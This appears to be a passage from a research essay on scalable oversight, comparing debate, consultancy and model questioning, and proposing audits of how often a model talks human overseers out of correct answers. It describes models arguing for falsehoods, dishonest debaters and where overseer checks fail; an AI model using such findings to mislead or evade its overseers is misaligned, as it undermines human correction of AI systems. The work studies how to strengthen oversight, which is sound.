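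Khan and colleagues came closest to isolating the reader's role. In one version of their 2024 debates, human judges only read the finished transcript, while in another they could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was identical in both. The researchers called this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. One possible explanation is that the opposing debater was already raising the objections that mattered.

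They also ran consultancy in two versions, one where people questioned the consultant and one where they only read. In the reading version, GPT-4 Turbo had asked the questions, so the human judge was close to a yoked reader, but of a model's questioning instead of a person's. Debate beat consultancy in both versions. The evidence for this was weaker when people asked their own questions (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.001). Questioning may therefore be of some use when there is no opponent, but a difference between two p-values is poor evidence of that.

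The judges in both experiments hadn't read the stories they were asked about, so they had no beliefs of their own to defend. The debaters could show them quotations that software had checked against the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had no tool for checking quotations, but people who read the debates still improved.

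Debate hasn't always helped. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes two experiments from 2022 in which Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns, written by people, didn't make judges more accurate. That paper's own experiments used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it helped a little or not at all.

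Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks, rather than when it has to overturn a belief. This would also fit their own results, since most people reading about exascale computing are in much the same position as a judge who hasn't seen the article.

### A single model that is usually right

Every consultant described so far argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes questioning look worse than it would with a decent model. The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough correction. Across both belief groups, people ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same, questioning a model that is right in a share p of cases would leave people with an accuracy of

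37% + 47% × p

People scored 70% after the debates, and questioning would match that once p was about 70%. This threshold is higher than the 55% at which talking to Claude stopped lowering quiz scores, because here questioning is compared with debate rather than with working alone. The table also includes the option of accepting whatever answer the model gives.

| How often the single model is right | Accept every answer | Question the model | Hear a debate |
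|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. People would probably trust a more reliable model more, so questioning it would give results closer to those of accepting every answer. Better debaters might also raise the numbers in the last column.

On these figures, an overseer who only wanted the highest share of correct final answers would accept every answer once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. But the overseer's job is to find errors, and this approach would catch none. If developers train the model on the overseer's verdicts, approving an error also trains the model to repeat it.

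*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this trade-off by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. The consultant chose the right answer in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of question. The judges, which were also models, found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued against its choice, the judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

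### How much questioning uncovers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave people a model that was usually right and told them so. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, they were right about 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which by itself got three of each person's four questions right. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking for specific facts first or presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation.

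People finished with 71% accuracy, significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying the model's answers. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, someone who began at 50% would have ended up 82% sure of the model's answer when it was right and 69% sure when it was wrong.

The model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and people found the right answer in 72 of those. It was right in the other 576, but people did not reach the right answer in roughly 100 of them, so they lost more right answers by doubting the model than they gained.

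Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time, without clearly contradicting itself. Another dozen involved problems such as people clicking on the wrong option by accident or learning nothing useful from the model. In the other 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies to different questions, or did both. Skilful questioning therefore corrected about 21% of the model's errors (40 of 192). This was real oversight, but it missed most of the errors of a model that was already weak at the time.

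More thorough checking didn't solve the problem. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version, focuses on a second experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 questions of the same kind, read GPT-4's answers, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. After around 16 hours of research each, participants were 73% accurate with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

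Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. When they found nothing to contradict an answer, many took that as support for it. One participant who didn't understand the legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

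Questioning may also have contributed less than it seemed to an earlier, more hopeful result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because hard questions also lead to long conversations. If they are right, the advantage over the model alone will shrink as models become able to answer every factual question their overseers can.

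They also write that they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who heard from a single leading model that was free to choose its answer. The favourable results for debate come from comparisons with a consultant told to lie half the time.

### Recording the overseer's answer first

The easiest change to an oversight procedure is to have overseers write down their own answer and a probability before they see anything from the model. This takes about a minute, and nobody can calculate either flip rate without it.

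It is unknown whether recording an answer first also protects people, because participants in all the recent experiments above did so and there is no group that didn't to compare them with. Recchia and colleagues' participants still drifted towards the model's wrong answers. A written answer might also make people more stubborn, which would lower the helpful flip rate as well as the harmful one.

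The probability can help decide which questions need a debate. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people who were right but had little confidence in their answer gave up that answer 41% of the time in consultancies and 12% in debates. Among those who were right and highly confident, the figures were 27% and 13%. If there is money for only some debates, the questions on which the overseer is unsure seem the best ones to debate.

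Some of the questions on which the overseer and the model agree should also get a debate, because agreement hides the errors they share. In 90 of the consultancy sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong ruling that the person had already made, and only 17 people (19%) corrected it. In debates, people corrected 45% of their wrong rulings.

### Giving the other side an advocate

Adding an opposing advocate is the best supported of these measures, and it doesn't necessarily take more of the overseer's time. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates between people ended after 2.7 rounds on average, compared with four for consultancies, and were about two-thirds as long. However, the developer has to pay for a second model to argue the other side.

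The larger problem is that somebody now argues against the model every time it is right. A model that is nearly always right would face many false objections, and an overseer who accepts one in ten of them could easily do more harm than good. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the overseer would otherwise accept every answer. Over 1,000 answers, an overseer who accepts one false objection in ten would reject 95 correct answers and could catch at most 50 errors.

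The honest debater also has to be competent. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Weak arguments from the honest side were also the most common cause of error in the debates run by Khan and colleagues. In principle, stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they may find better ways to defend a falsehood.

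Some errors were the judges' fault and would be easy to prevent. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations.

Recchia and colleagues tried a lighter version of debate, in which half the people in the first study read a short argument for each answer before they questioned GPT-3.5. These people moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. Their probabilities were also less well calibrated. Adding one argument per side takes almost no effort, so it may be worth doing, but it doesn't replace a debate in which each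 side has to answer the other.

### Revealing answers to known questions

A developer can mix questions with known answers into the overseer's work and reveal the answers afterwards. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback made people trust a reliable advisor more and an unreliable one less, but left the harmful flip rate about the same overall. The feedback should therefore help most when overseers misjudge how good a model is.

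Nobody has measured how much feedback helps people judge debates. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session so they could learn from their mistakes, but acknowledged that this may not be possible when a system is in real use. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback once their judges had finished training. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell from their results how much the feedback helped.

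If one question in five has a known answer, a fifth of the overseer's time goes on work the developer doesn't need done. Somebody also has to write these questions and be sure of the answers. An overseer who has seen the answer can't be tested on that question again, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. The questions with known answers also need to look like all the others, or overseers will take special care over them.

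### Combining several overseers

Several overseers can judge the same argument separately and then vote. Carro and colleagues tested this by reusing data from 216 people who had read debates in three of their experiments. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to more confident people's votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

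The weighted vote was the most accurate method they tried with people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72, the same lead it had before anyone had read a debate. This gives little reason to prefer it, though asking for a confidence rating takes almost no effort.

Voting itself improved accuracy by about as much as basic probability predicts. People in those three experiments were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 63% of the time, so a developer who pays for three overseers instead of one gains roughly four percentage points.

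Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of three will be right about 43% of the time. This is a risk on subjects where most people share a misconception. In the groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the majority was right in only 42% of cases even after the debate. Extra votes also add less if overseers who read the same debate fall for the same false argument, because their mistakes are then not independent.

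Overseers should probably vote without discussing the question first. Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss the question in small groups after reading a debate. The discussion made them surer of what they already thought, raising their average confidence from 66% to 71%, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Replacing some human judges with models would be cheaper, but the evidence on how well models judge debates conflicts. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, and it reached the correct answer after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some model judges more accurate and others less accurate, and that larger panels of models did no better than small ones.

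### Auditing the harmful flip rate

An organisation that relies on human overseers can measure how often a model talks them out of correct answers. Suppose it gives them questions with known answers, records what they think first, and lets them argue with the model as usual. Of 100 answers that were correct at the start, 20 are wrong at the end. The estimate of h is 20%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

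20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 20% ± 8%

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Halving that margin would take four times as many correct answers.

Collecting the 100 initially correct answers also takes more than 100 questions. If overseers start out right 70% of the time, the organisation needs about 143 questions. At 11 minutes each, the average in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, that takes 26 hours. The other 43 answers give an estimate of the helpful flip rate. If the model corrects 15 of them, g is 35% and accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, but the margin of error on that change is about eight points. The audit would then show that overseers lose correct answers, but not whether arguing with the model makes them less accurate overall.

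The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If ten overseers contribute ten correct answers each, and some overseers are much easier to persuade than others, each person's answers will resemble each other. A modest correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person would widen the interval to about 9% to 31%. It's better to have many overseers answer a few questions each than the reverse.

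The model doesn't cause every harmful flip. Rahman and colleagues recorded 135 sessions in which the person had already ruled correctly and the consultant argued for that ruling. In 14 of them (10%), the person switched to the wrong ruling. Some may have distrusted the consultant, and others may have changed their minds on a second look. An audit should therefore count flips separately according to whether the model was right or wrong, and have some overseers answer twice with no argument in between.

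An audit of this size is also too small to choose between procedures. If adding an opposing advocate cut h from 20% to 10%, the organisation would need about 200 initially correct answers under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Questions that nobody can check

An audit can only use questions that somebody can answer, while scalable oversight is for questions that nobody can check. There are several reasons to expect the harmful flip rate to be higher on the questions that nobody can check.

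On a question at the limit of human knowledge, overseers will know less that could help them resist a false argument. A higher h would mean that their own judgment is less of a check on the model. It needn't mean a larger loss of accuracy, because they may also start with fewer correct answers to lose.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than errors a model makes on its own. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had told it to defend one. The paper suggests this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, an audit that has the model argue for false answers to random questions will make overseers look better at catching errors than they are.

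Results don't transfer reliably even between questions that people can check. Recchia and colleagues found that conversations ending in right answers were shorter for factual questions, but they found no such pattern for questions about long stories. Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a subject and then answer a question about another aspect. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

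Researchers can partly simulate overseeing a model that knows more than its overseer by choosing questions that experts can answer and the overseer can't. Most of the experiments in this section did something like this. The researcher still has an answer key, but the model defends only claims that some human understands. Its best arguments for claims that no human understands may be of a different kind.

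A high harmful flip rate on questions with known answers is therefore a clear warning, because overseers are unlikely to do better when they know less, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that they would keep their correct answers on other questions. An organisation could learn more by repeating the audit at several levels of difficulty. If h is 10% on questions that most overseers can answer, 20% on those that only specialists can, and 35% on those that took specialists a week, it would be reckless to assume that h is 10% on questions that even specialists can't answer.

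Some questions can only be checked later, such as whether new software will cope with next month's traffic or whether an experiment will work. The organisation can record the overseer's answer before and after the argument, wait for the result, and then calculate both flip rates. This is slow and only works for claims that can eventually be checked, but it ensures that neither the overseer nor the person who set the question could have known the answer at the time.
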